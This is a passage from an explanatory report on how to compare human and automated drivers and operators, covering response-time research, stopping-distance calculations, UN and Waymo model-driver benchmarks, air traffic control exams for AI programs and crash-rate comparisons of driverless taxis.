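The recordings are also biased because they include only crashes and near-crashes, so drivers who braked early and smoothly are missing. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may distort their results but doubt that it explains them. The braking pattern they found also predicted 73% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies, which did not select events by outcome. Those averages ranged from about one to three seconds for the same basic emergency, depending on how quickly it developed.

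One explanation is that drivers accumulate evidence until they have enough to act. Suppose a driver brakes after collecting six units of evidence that a collision is coming. If the vehicle ahead stops dead, the driver might collect all six in the first second and respond after one second. If it slows gently, the driver might collect one unit in the first second, two in the second and three in the third, and so respond after three seconds. The later response doesn't mean the driver was making less effort. Evidence against danger also counts. A driver who sees the vehicle ahead signal to leave the road expects it to go, and may brake very late if it stops instead.

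In the simplest mathematical version, the evidence *D* changes over a short time *dt* by *dD* = *v dt* + *σ dW*. The first term is the steady build-up, at a rate *v* that depends on how strong the signs of danger are. The second is random noise, which is why one driver may respond at different times to identical situations.

Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply evidence-accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons found that accumulating evidence explained the timing of responses better than a fixed delay did. But the models didn't consistently beat other kinds of model, and most had been tested only on the data used to build them. Bontje and colleagues disclose that 23 of the 28 publications had at least one of them as an author. So although there are strong reasons not to assume a single human response time, the evidence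 for any particular replacement is still weak.

Accumulation models also need a starting point. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild (2023)* notes that real traffic often provides no clear moment from which to measure response time, and describes a proposal to start at the first surprising evidence of a conflict. This is sensible, but it makes the start depend on what the person expected. At Jimblebar, the water cart's driver had no reason for surprise until the truck showed signs of turning. A driver in the truck would have known about the turn, and might have been surprised only on realising that the cart was not going to give way. Their response times would then have differed even if both had braked at the same instant.

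### When a slower response is better

*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator data with recordings of ordinary driving to study how drivers respond when an oncoming vehicle crosses the centre line. When the vehicle crossed 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers waited about 1.5 seconds and began braking about 1.0 second before impact. When it crossed 3.5 seconds before impact, they waited about 2.2 seconds and began braking about 1.3 seconds before impact. Drivers who had the extra second of warning therefore spent most of it waiting.

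Delaying a response to an oncoming driver in the wrong lane may help, because that driver may return to the proper lane. Somebody who swerves at once may swerve into the space that the other driver is about to use. In the events where the oncoming driver did return, Muttart and colleagues found that delayed responses were associated with successful avoidance.

Johnson and colleagues, two of whom work for Waymo, tested how much the outcome depends on this uncertainty. They had 64 people drive a simulator at about 65 km/h. After roughly 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car moved into the driver's lane. If the driver did not respond, the cars would collide 5.15 seconds after the oncoming car began to move over. Each driver faced the emergency once, in one of three versions.

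| Path of the oncoming car | Drivers who avoided a collision |
|---|---|
| Crossed the lane to its far edge, leaving room near the centre of the road | 19 of 21 |
| Stayed near the centre line, leaving room at the edge of the road | 20 of 21 |
| Came straight down the middle of the lane | 3 of 22 |

People with similar skills and the same amount of time nearly always succeeded when they could see an escape route, and nearly always failed when they couldn't. In the third version, drivers could still escape by steering towards the centre of the road without braking. Three did, but only one of them also stayed on the road. An engineer reconstructing that crash could truthfully report that a human driver could have avoided it, even though 86% of the drivers didn't.

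Johnson and colleagues warn against judging drivers' decisions in hindsight. Some earlier researchers had called it irrational to steer in the direction the other vehicle was moving, because drivers who did so usually crashed. But the researchers had programmed that vehicle to keep going, and if it had stopped or turned back, the same manoeuvre might have avoided a crash. In one of these earlier experiments, drivers who steered the successful way took an average of 3.38 seconds to begin steering, while those who steered the other way took 1.41 seconds. A comparison based only on speed would have ranked the second group higher.

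Machines face the same uncertainty. An autonomous truck may brake sooner than any person, and braking sooner usually helps, but to choose which way to steer it has to predict what the other driver will do. To compare it fairly with people, researchers would have to record which manoeuvre each chose and how it turned out, as well as when it began. They would also have to judge both on the information available to them at the time.

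### Would a driver have stopped the truck?

The water cart collision shows how much depends on the response time an investigator assumes. A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect plus the distance it covers while braking, or *vt* + *v*²/2*a* for a speed *v*, a response time *t* and a steady braking rate *a*.

The truck's speed of about 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, comes from WorkSafe WA. The braking rate, the distance at which the hazard appears and the human response time are assumptions. If the truck brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 20.6 metres to stop once braking starts. Suppose the hazard appears 40 metres ahead and does not move.

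| Assumed response time | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Result with a hazard at 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6 metres | 26 metres | Stops with 14 metres to spare |
| 1.5 seconds | 17 metres | 37 metres | Stops with 3 metres to spare |
| 2.5 seconds | 28 metres | 48 metres | Hits the hazard at about 25 km/h |

All three response times lie within the published range, but a human driver would have avoided the crash only by responding within about 1.75 seconds. An expert witness for the truck's manufacturer could therefore choose 2.5 seconds and conclude that a human driver would have crashed too, while a witness for the injured driver could choose 1.5 seconds and conclude the opposite.

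That limit depends on the other assumptions. If the truck can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, perhaps because it is loaded or the road is wet, the driver has to respond within about 0.8 seconds. At 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 2.2 seconds. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, points out that brakes take time to engage after a driver presses the pedal. If they took half a second, the limit in the original calculation would fall from 1.75 seconds to 1.25. Braking also builds up gradually, and Markkula and colleagues found that it built up more slowly in trucks and buses than in cars. Most importantly, the water cart was moving towards the truck, so the real gap would have closed faster than the calculation assumes.

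The distance and the response time aren't independent either, because people tend to respond faster to closer hazards. At 40 km/h, an obstacle 40 metres away is 3.6 seconds from impact, which gives a looming ratio of about 0.28, above the level at which most drivers in the recordings soon braked. If a haul truck driver behaved like the drivers who looked up to find a vehicle looming, a response time of 0.5 seconds would be more realistic than 2.5. But those drivers were approaching a vehicle in their own lane, usually on a public road. Nobody knows whether the result applies to a water cart approaching an unmarked intersection in a pit at night.

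A better answer would be a probability. Muttart and colleagues found that the standard deviation of response times in head-on conflicts was about half the average. If haul truck drivers' times vary by the same proportion around an average of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 70% of drivers would stop within 40 metres. The share would be nearly 90% with an average of 1.1 seconds and just under half with an average of two seconds. Without measurements of haul truck drivers' response times, even an investigator who knew the distance and the braking rate exactly could say only that between about half and nine-tenths of drivers would have avoided the collision.

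### Trained crews in real emergencies

Two famous emergencies suggest that airline pilots are less predictable in a crisis than in routine flying, even though their training and procedures should make them among the most predictable people at work.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. The aircraft lost almost all thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Everyone on board survived. During the investigation, pilots flew the same emergency in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, CBS News reported. The simulations showed that the aircraft could have reached LaGuardia, but only barely, if the captain had turned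 back immediately.

Those flights alone don't show that the captain chose wrongly. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* explains that, to make it back, he would have had to decide with little or no time to assess the situation. A pilot in a simulator who already knows what has happened and what to try doesn't need that time, but a real crew has to establish that both engines have failed, see whether they will restart and consider where else to land. The documents released by the safety board described the river as the better choice under the circumstances.

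Researchers later used flight-planning software to show that the aircraft could still have reached a LaGuardia runway if it had started its approach within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. After that, a river landing was likely. The software produced each landing plan in less than a second, which is a good reason to give pilots such a tool. It doesn't prove that a machine in command would have brought the passengers back to the airport, because the researchers had set the software to plan a landing without thrust. It didn't have to determine that the engines would not recover.

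A mistaken assumption about pilots contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both, software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, activated when it should not have. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the safety assessment had assumed pilots would recognise such a failure and respond correctly, and that the pilots' responses in both crashes did not match this assumption.

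The pilots had faced several alarms at once. According to Aerospace America, the safety board found that the combined alarms did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quotes Dana Schulze, the board's director of aviation safety, as saying that the actual scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator". Schulze added that years of research had shown that competing alarms can keep pilots from responding as designers intend. The board said it had compared the assumptions with events and had not analysed what the pilots should have done, so the difference between the assumptions and events isn't evidence that they were bad pilots.

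The NTSB also criticised the guidance behind the assumption. Its letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, listed the guidance's assumptions about how pilots respond to flight control failures as a safety problem. It recommended that manufacturers consider how every possible cockpit alert might affect pilots' recognition and response. Designers of mine control rooms could do the same, since a failing truck might set off a dozen alarms while a controller is already dealing with another truck that has stalled.

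Overestimating how well people respond in emergencies can make a machine look either worse or better. If an investigator assumes that drivers respond faster than they do, an autonomous truck looks worse by comparison. If a manufacturer assumes the same of a supervisor who must step in when the truck fails, the truck looks safer than it is. A company might therefore prefer to assume slow drivers when comparing its machine with people, and quick supervisors when explaining what happens if the machine breaks down. A regulator should ask for the evidence behind both assumptions and check that they are consistent.

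### Putting a number on human error

Engineers who assess nuclear plants, railways and chemical works have to estimate how often people make mistakes without waiting for accidents. They use human reliability analysis, which breaks a job into tasks and gives each one a probability of error. The result goes into the same calculation as the probability that a pump or a valve will fail.

One well-known method, the human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART), starts with a basic error probability for the type of task. The analyst then lists the conditions that make an error more likely, such as time pressure. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges how strongly the condition applies, as a proportion *p* between 0 and 1. The analyst then multiplies the basic probability by (*m* − 1)*p* + 1 for each condition.

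Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller has to stop an autonomous truck when an alarm sounds, and people fail at this type of task once in 100 attempts. Time pressure can make an error up to nine times as likely. The analyst thinks it applies at half strength, so its factor is (9 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 5. A confusing display can make an error up to four times as likely and also applies at half strength, so its factor is 2.5. The estimated probability of failure is 0.01 × 5 × 2.5, or 12.5%.

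The calculation is useful because it shows what to fix. For example, a clear display would reduce the estimate to 5%. But a second analyst might judge that the controller faces the full time pressure, which would raise the first factor to 9 and the estimate to 22.5%. The two analysts would agree about the method, the task and the display, and still differ by almost a factor of two. The percentages depend heavily on the analysts' judgement, even though they look like measurements.

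Such predictions are hard to test on real crews because the errors that matter most are rare. Suppose an analyst predicts that a crew will fail at a task once in 1,000 attempts, and 20 crews then perform it in a simulator without a failure. That result fits the prediction, but it doesn't rule out a much higher failure rate. Even if the true rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Simulators are much better at exposing an estimate that is far too optimistic. If three of the 20 crews failed, the analyst's figure would almost certainly be wrong, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce three or more failures in only about one in a million such tests.

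Autonomous machines make human performance harder to assess. Thieme and colleagues write that current methods often take too little account of automation and may suit simple, repetitive tasks that people no longer do once a machine takes over. They see more promise in newer methods based on how people think. They add that the nuclear industry has long monitored equipment from control rooms, and that analysts often don't use data from similar systems. Those data could be a starting point for assessing people who supervise mine trucks remotely, although they may have less training and messier surroundings than nuclear operators.

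### What would have to be recorded

Ordinary accident records can't fill these gaps. Johnson and colleagues mention two studies of real crashes, based on reconstructions or on data from the vehicles. One found that drivers had tried to avoid the crash in 32% of cases, and the other in 100%. The quality of the records probably explains this disagreement, since a late or gentle press on the brake may leave no trace for an investigator to find. In the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed, drivers braked in 96% of the events.

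Crash videos can help compare people and machines only if they cover both. *SAVeD (2025)* collects social media videos of crashes and near misses involving cars with driver assistance systems, and measures how long before a crash each car began to avoid it. According to the paper, these times can't yet be compared with those of human drivers, because the usual human figures come mainly from experiments. The researchers plan to add crashes of cars driven by people. Even then, measuring response time would require identifying when the danger became visible, because the current measure starts only at the first avoiding action. People also choose which videos to post, and few post uneventful stops.

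To compare its drivers with autonomous trucks, a mine would need to record the trucks people drive in the same detail as the autonomous ones. That means recording the positions and speeds of all nearby vehicles, the view ahead, where the driver is looking, and every movement of the pedals and steering wheel. The measurements would also need to be frequent. In many of the events Markkula and colleagues studied, the speed signal updated only once a second, and in that time a haul truck at 40 km/h travels far enough to change the result of the stopping calculation.

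The mine should record continuously, because a system that saves only hard braking will miss drivers who slow early enough to avoid it. Continuous recording would also partly answer Hancock. If the mine applied one definition of a dangerous situation to all its vehicles, such as two vehicles on course to meet within five seconds, it could count how many each kind of driver met and how many each resolved. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but equally so for people and machines.

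Collecting enough events would take a lot of driving. The American project that supplied most of Markkula and colleagues' data followed 3,147 drivers over more than 80 million kilometres and recorded 46 rear-end crashes and 211 near-crashes, or roughly one event every 300,000 kilometres. A fleet the size of Roy Hill's, if its 78 trucks never stopped and averaged 20 km/h, would cover about 14 million kilometres a year and, at the American rate, have about 44 such events. The rate in a mine could be very different, but a few large mines that pooled their recordings might learn something useful within a few years.

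Drivers would have good reason to object to a camera pointed at their faces if managers could use the footage to discipline them. They might also cover the camera or drive unnaturally, which would spoil the data. A mine would probably get better data if it agreed with its workers beforehand that only safety researchers could see the recordings.

Investigators could then say much more about individual accidents. Thieme and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators established that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not predicted her path correctly or slowed down, and that the person supervising it was looking at a phone. A comparable measurement from the truck at Jimblebar could have replaced the 40 metres assumed in the stopping calculation. The mine could also have replayed the approach in a simulator for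 experienced haul truck drivers, without telling them what was coming, and counted how many stopped in time.

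## Testing machines against simulated and model humans

Researchers can use counterfactual simulation to estimate what a person would have done in a machine's place. They reconstruct the event on a computer from recordings or crash reports, then replace the real driver's actions with those of a substitute. The substitute may be the machine, a person in a simulator, or a model driver, which is a set of equations for how a defined human driver would respond. The other vehicles usually repeat their original movements. Unlike a crash rate, this method can estimate the outcome of a single collision with a different driver. With a model driver, the result depends on how well the equations describe a person and on which person researchers choose to model.

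### The drivers in the UN regulation

Regulators already use two model drivers, both in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that steer and brake a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. The drafters expected machines to avoid some crashes that people can't.

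One situation they cover is a cut-in, where a car in the next lane suddenly moves in front. The first model driver does not react to the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. Once the car strays further, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The model driver never steers, and brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under two seconds.

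In this example, an automated car is travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road when a car doing 36 km/h in the next lane begins to cut in. The slower car is 20 metres ahead when it passes the 0.375-metre limit, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The table shows how much of the gap the first model driver uses before the two speeds match and the danger is over.

| Stage | Time | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
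| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 seconds | 4.0 metres |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 seconds | 7.5 metres |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 seconds | 5.5 metres |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 seconds | 3.9 metres |

The model driver needs about 21 metres to avoid the other car but has only 20, so it hits the car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h. By this standard the crash is unpreventable, and a machine that had the same crash would pass, even though a machine that began braking after half a second, instead of 1.15 seconds, would have needed less than 15 metres. With a gap of 25 metres, the model driver would have avoided the crash, so the machine would have had to avoid it too in order to pass.

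The second model driver tries to anticipate a collision by checking whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had gone past. Suppose the other car is moving sideways at one metre per second and the sides of the two cars are 1.7 metres apart. It would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, while the automated car needs more than three seconds to pass it. The second model driver therefore detects a risk at the first sideways movement and starts braking 0.75 seconds later, about 0.8 seconds before the first model would. It brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. When it starts braking, about 16 metres of the gap remain, and hard braking needs only about 11 metres.

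So the same cut-in is unpreventable according to one model and preventable according to the other. The regulation offers both as guidance.

### How real drivers handled the same cut-ins

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found no earlier test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran both on 38 real near-crashes. The recordings came from the American project that also supplied most of the rear-end events described in the previous section. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked hard. They traced the slower car's path from the video, removed the real driver's braking, and kept the following car at a constant speed until the model driver's rules required it to brake.

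| Driver | Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | Median difference from the real driver | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drivers | 63% | None | 0 |
| First UN model | 35% | 0.5 seconds later | 3 |
| Second UN model | 71% | 0.7 seconds earlier | 0 |

The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It crashed in three of the 24 events where the driver's response mattered, which is more worrying than three crashes in all 38 events. In the other 14, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had reacted.

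Olleja and colleagues attribute the three crashes to the model driver not reacting faster when the situation is more urgent. It waits 1.15 seconds before braking whether the other car drifts or swerves. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second would have just crossed the lane line when the model driver started braking. At 1.5 metres per second, it would already be in front of the automated car. This explanation fits the three crashes, which happened when the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

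The second model, by contrast, often brakes too early. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of those, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A benchmark like this may label a crash preventable that no careful person could have prevented, because the model driver had already slowed down for a harmless wobble. That is unfair to manufacturers, but a benchmark whose model driver brakes too late seems worse, since a machine could pass it and still crash where ordinary people don't.

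The real drivers were also an imperfect benchmark. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders. Drivers who slowed early are mostly missing, as they were from the rear-end recordings, but the researchers also left out events in which distraction had played a part. They think the sample was closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful and competent ones. If they are right, a model of a careful driver should brake somewhat earlier than these people did, which makes the first model's late braking harder to justify and some of the second model's early braking reasonable.

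The real drivers also had no crashes in the sample, because the researchers had excluded crashes. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original collection were crashes. At that rate, a sample of 38 would include fewer than one crash on average.

Fitting a model to real driving doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a driver. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of a published model on 3,279 lane changes that people made in motorway traffic. The researchers trained the model on each lane change and then put it in the same situation, where it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Engineers had intended the model to help automated cars predict other drivers, not to serve as a benchmark, but the same check would suit any model used as one.

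### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own model driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which is sober and awake and never looks away from the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that NIEON's response time is not fixed. As in the research on real drivers, it is measured from the first surprise and is shorter when the danger develops quickly.

Waymo used this model as a pass mark for its software before starting driverless services. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no human drives like the model, because everybody looks away sometimes. They also gave the model an advantage that no person has, because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. This is generous, given how many people in the simulator experiment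 by Johnson and colleagues hit an oncoming car because they couldn't tell which way it would go.

The technical paper *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports Waymo's best-known results, which date from 2022. The researchers started with fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In reconstructions of those crashes, they replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's sudden action with Waymo's software as it was at the time of the study. They excluded crashes in which another vehicle would have struck the car from behind. In 16 cases the software still faced a conflict that needed an urgent response, and the researchers ran the model driver through the same 16.

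| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software left 7% of the original injury risk, less than half the 16% left by the model driver. The difference in crashes prevented was only two, and a different set of 16 crashes might easily have given another result. The results are also several years old and come from one suburban area. Still, they are reasonable evidence that the software responded at least as well as a very attentive person in these emergencies.

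These comparisons are much less useful for judging which driver would have stayed out of the emergency. As Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, the model driver starts from whatever the machine did before the conflict, including its speed and position. This helps the model driver if the machine was approaching cautiously. Waymo reports that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car turning across its path. But if the machine approached too fast, the model driver does too, so the comparison can't reveal the mistake.

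### A child outside a school

A recent crash shows why the approach speed matters. On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The police reported no injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported the claim but warned that the comparison is "not that simple".

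A rough calculation suggests that, if both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human crashes at 14 mph instead of 6 mph because they started braking about 0.3 seconds later. An attentive person could plausibly be that much slower than a machine. But the delay is smaller than the differences in braking time between the UN models and real drivers, so the 14 mph figure is reliable only if the model is very accurate.

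If Waymo calculated the figure in the way Scanlon and colleagues describe, it assumed that the human driver approached at the same 17 mph as the car. A person who responded 0.3 seconds later than the car but had been driving at 13 mph would also have hit the child at about 6 mph, assuming she was in the same place. Many drivers would not have been going that slowly outside a school at half past eight in the morning, and nobody knows whether an attentive one would have been. The model covers only what a human would have done after the child appeared, but a parent might reasonably care just as much about the driver's behavior in the ten seconds before that.

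### A model driver that can fail

Waymo (2026) announced a new model, the Reference Driver (ReD), in June 2026 and says it uses the model to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. The earlier model mainly predicted when a person would react. The new one also simulates the choice between braking and swerving, and keeps updating that choice as the situation changes. People don't have to annotate each scenario by hand, so engineers could apply the model to thousands of scenarios.

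*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated human driver. The simulated driver has imperfect eyesight and can't detect that a vehicle is approaching if the vehicle's image is growing too slowly. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, assuming at first that the vehicle will follow the rules of the road, and estimates how badly its own current plan is likely to go. Once it has accumulated enough evidence that the plan is wrong, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best of them.

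In one simulation, the model driver was following another car at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake. Nobody had set the 1.4-second total in advance. With a much longer gap, the model would typically have taken longer to brake.

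The researchers then tested the model on the three oncoming-car emergencies that Johnson and colleagues had given to people in a simulator. In the version where 19 of the 22 people crashed, the model crashed 82% of the time. Like the people, it nearly always avoided a crash when the oncoming car stayed near the centre line, but it typically began steering at least half a second later. Schumann and colleagues can't yet fully explain this difference.

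The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit this experiment and the data on braking behind another car. They then tested it more fairly on data from a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned into the driver's path at an intersection. For this test, they left the model's settings unchanged and used only each person's first emergency. They report a close match there too.

This is better evidence than either UN model had when it entered the regulation, but four of the paper's seven authors are Waymo employees. Although Waymo describes the model as a careful and competent driver, the researchers tuned it to behave like the people in their data, who were not selected for being especially careful or competent. A machine that beats the model may therefore have outperformed only an ordinary attentive driver.

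When Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the hardest version fell from 82% to 52%. The smaller number of plans matches people better, but someone who wanted a stricter benchmark could justify the larger one. The machine's relative performance would then change even though its software had not.

### Giving machines the trainees' exam

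In air traffic control, machines can be tested without a model human because the profession already has an exam. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted it for machines in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Their work was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course in which they direct simulated aircraft through fictional airspace. They must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

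The researchers rebuilt the course's exercises in their own simulator. About 30 were available for practice, and the researchers hid the exam exercises from the machines, as the college does with trainees. Each machine then controlled traffic in three half-hour exams while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports and graded each skill. To pass, a candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill.

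They tested two programs. Hawk follows rules its developers drew up after interviewing experts, and Falcon searches mathematically for efficient routes. The table shows whether the assessor found each skill satisfactory.

| Program and date of exam | Controlling aircraft | Planning ahead | Coordinating with neighbouring airspace | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
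| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Both programs failed on safety, even though the assessor's comments record that each kept its aircraft far enough apart. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, a pilot responds slowly or the wind changes. The programs' instructions happened to keep the aircraft apart but did not ensure it. A researcher who counted only conflicts would have given both programs full marks for safety, and a mine that judges its trucks by collisions alone could miss unsafe decisions in the same way.

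Experts disagree, which is a drawback of relying on them. To measure how much they disagree, the researchers mixed recordings of human trainees with recordings of the programs and asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 runs. The average correlation between the instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically. That is moderate agreement, so one instructor's opinion is weak evidence by itself. But the instructors agreed about as well on machines as on people, which suggests that the machines' unfamiliar behaviour didn't confuse them.

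The exam also leaves out much of the job. Machines sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so the exam didn't test them on speaking to pilots, and the researchers omitted the human factors part of the course, which covers topics such as recovering from mistakes. Passing would show only that a program had reached the level of someone near the start of training. Carvell and colleagues don't report how trainees scored on the same three exams, so the results compare the programs with a standard, not with people. Hawk's engineers had also read detailed comments on its first attempt before it took the second. If the second attempt used the same exercises, some of Hawk's improvement may reflect preparation for them.

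Other workplaces could adapt this approach if they already have a demanding test for people. A mine that assesses its truck drivers on a simulator could give the same assessment to the software that drives its trucks, with instructors judging how it approached a hazard as well as whether it hit anything. An employer that lets people drive after a brief induction has no comparable test to give the software.

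### Who chooses the human and who checks the result

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that whoever builds the model decides how good the human is. The two UN models give different results for the cut-in at 20 metres, and a manufacturer whose machine crashes there would prefer the slower one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* sets out proposed UN wording that would treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they had applied it, and regulators wouldn't presume that any one approach was better. Britain's legal standard of a careful and competent driver leaves a similar choice open. This flexibility makes sense when roads and habits differ between countries, but it also lets a company choose a model human that favours its machine.

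Waymo can reply that it chose a model driver that is hard to beat, since almost no one on the road always pays attention and always picks the best of three manoeuvres. This is a good defence of that model, but a weaker one of its successor, which can fail in the ways people do. Regulators could also ask for results against several model drivers. Which model is right would matter little if the machine beat all of them, but the conclusion would clearly depend on the model if it beat only the slowest.

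Developers often own the simulator as well. Their engineers know which scenarios it contains, and could improve the software on those without making it safer elsewhere. The simulator may also give the machine clearer sensor data than it would get on a wet road at night. Kusano and colleagues partly address this by feeding the software sensor data recorded on a test track and checking simulated results against physical tests. They also accept that parts of the human model require expert judgement, which an outsider would want to examine. Olleja and colleagues used open-source software and public versions of the UN models, so anyone with access to the driving data could repeat much of their work. Waymo has released the research code for its new model under a licence that allows academic but not commercial use. This lets outsiders check the human model, but to check the machine's results they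 would still need the company's driving software or records of what it did.

Ownership doesn't always produce flattering results. The Project Bluebird researchers built both the programs and the test, and published the failing grades.

Another weakness is the choice of events. All the Chandler crashes killed someone, so the drivers involved had failed every time, and comparing the machine with them would be very unfair to people. Using a model driver instead makes the comparison much fairer, as the ten crashes it prevented show, but the events stay the same. They can't include an emergency that people routinely escape and a machine would not, because there was no fatal crash to reconstruct. They also can't include a crash that only a machine would cause, perhaps by stopping suddenly for a plastic bag. Waymo adds scenarios from its own test driving and from experts' knowledge of the software,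 which helps cover hazards that somebody has noticed or imagined.

Near-crashes have the opposite bias, since people avoided a crash in all of them. Using both kinds of event would be fairer than using either alone, but the results would still need to be weighted by how often each situation arises. Kusano and colleagues don't weight their scenarios this way, and say they aren't trying to estimate a crash rate.

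Independent validation would require someone other than the developer to fix the human model's settings and then run it on events its makers had never seen. Olleja and colleagues argue that these events should include both crashes and near-crashes, and that a model should match when people brake as well as whether they crash. It should probably also reproduce the variation among people, because a single simulated driver can't show whether a machine beats nearly everyone or only slightly more than half. The tester would then fix the machine's software version and run it on a second hidden set of events.

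A mine would need to do more preliminary work. The first UN model brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared, while the stopping calculation for the Jimblebar truck assumed 3. The model's 0.375-metre limit also has no meaning at an intersection that exists only in software. Engineers could fit a new model to recordings of haul truck drivers at one mine and test it on drivers at another. Until then, a simulation of a human driver meeting the water cart would mostly reflect its developers' assumptions about haul truck drivers.

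## What crash rates show about driverless taxis and human drivers

Researchers can also compare machines with people by dividing each group's crashes by the miles it drove. If the roads and conditions are similar, the difference between the two rates shows which group did less harm, whatever the reasons. This method doesn't require knowing how either group reacts in an emergency and, unlike simulation, doesn't depend on a model of a human driver.

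Driving is also one of the most dangerous things people do at work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 fatal work injuries in 2023, of which 1,942 (about 37%) happened in transport incidents. A taxi driver is at work for the whole journey, and a driverless taxi makes nearly every operational decision the driver would have made.

### How IIHS counted the crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain how IIHS calculated its figure of 68% fewer crashes. Their main difficulty was that companies report crashes far more thoroughly than human drivers do. From 2021 until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact involving an automated vehicle, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. By contrast, more than half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

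The researchers started with 1,692 company reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 because the incident happened off public roads, a person had been driving, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

For each crash, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They then counted every maybe as a yes, which makes the driverless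 taxis look worse.

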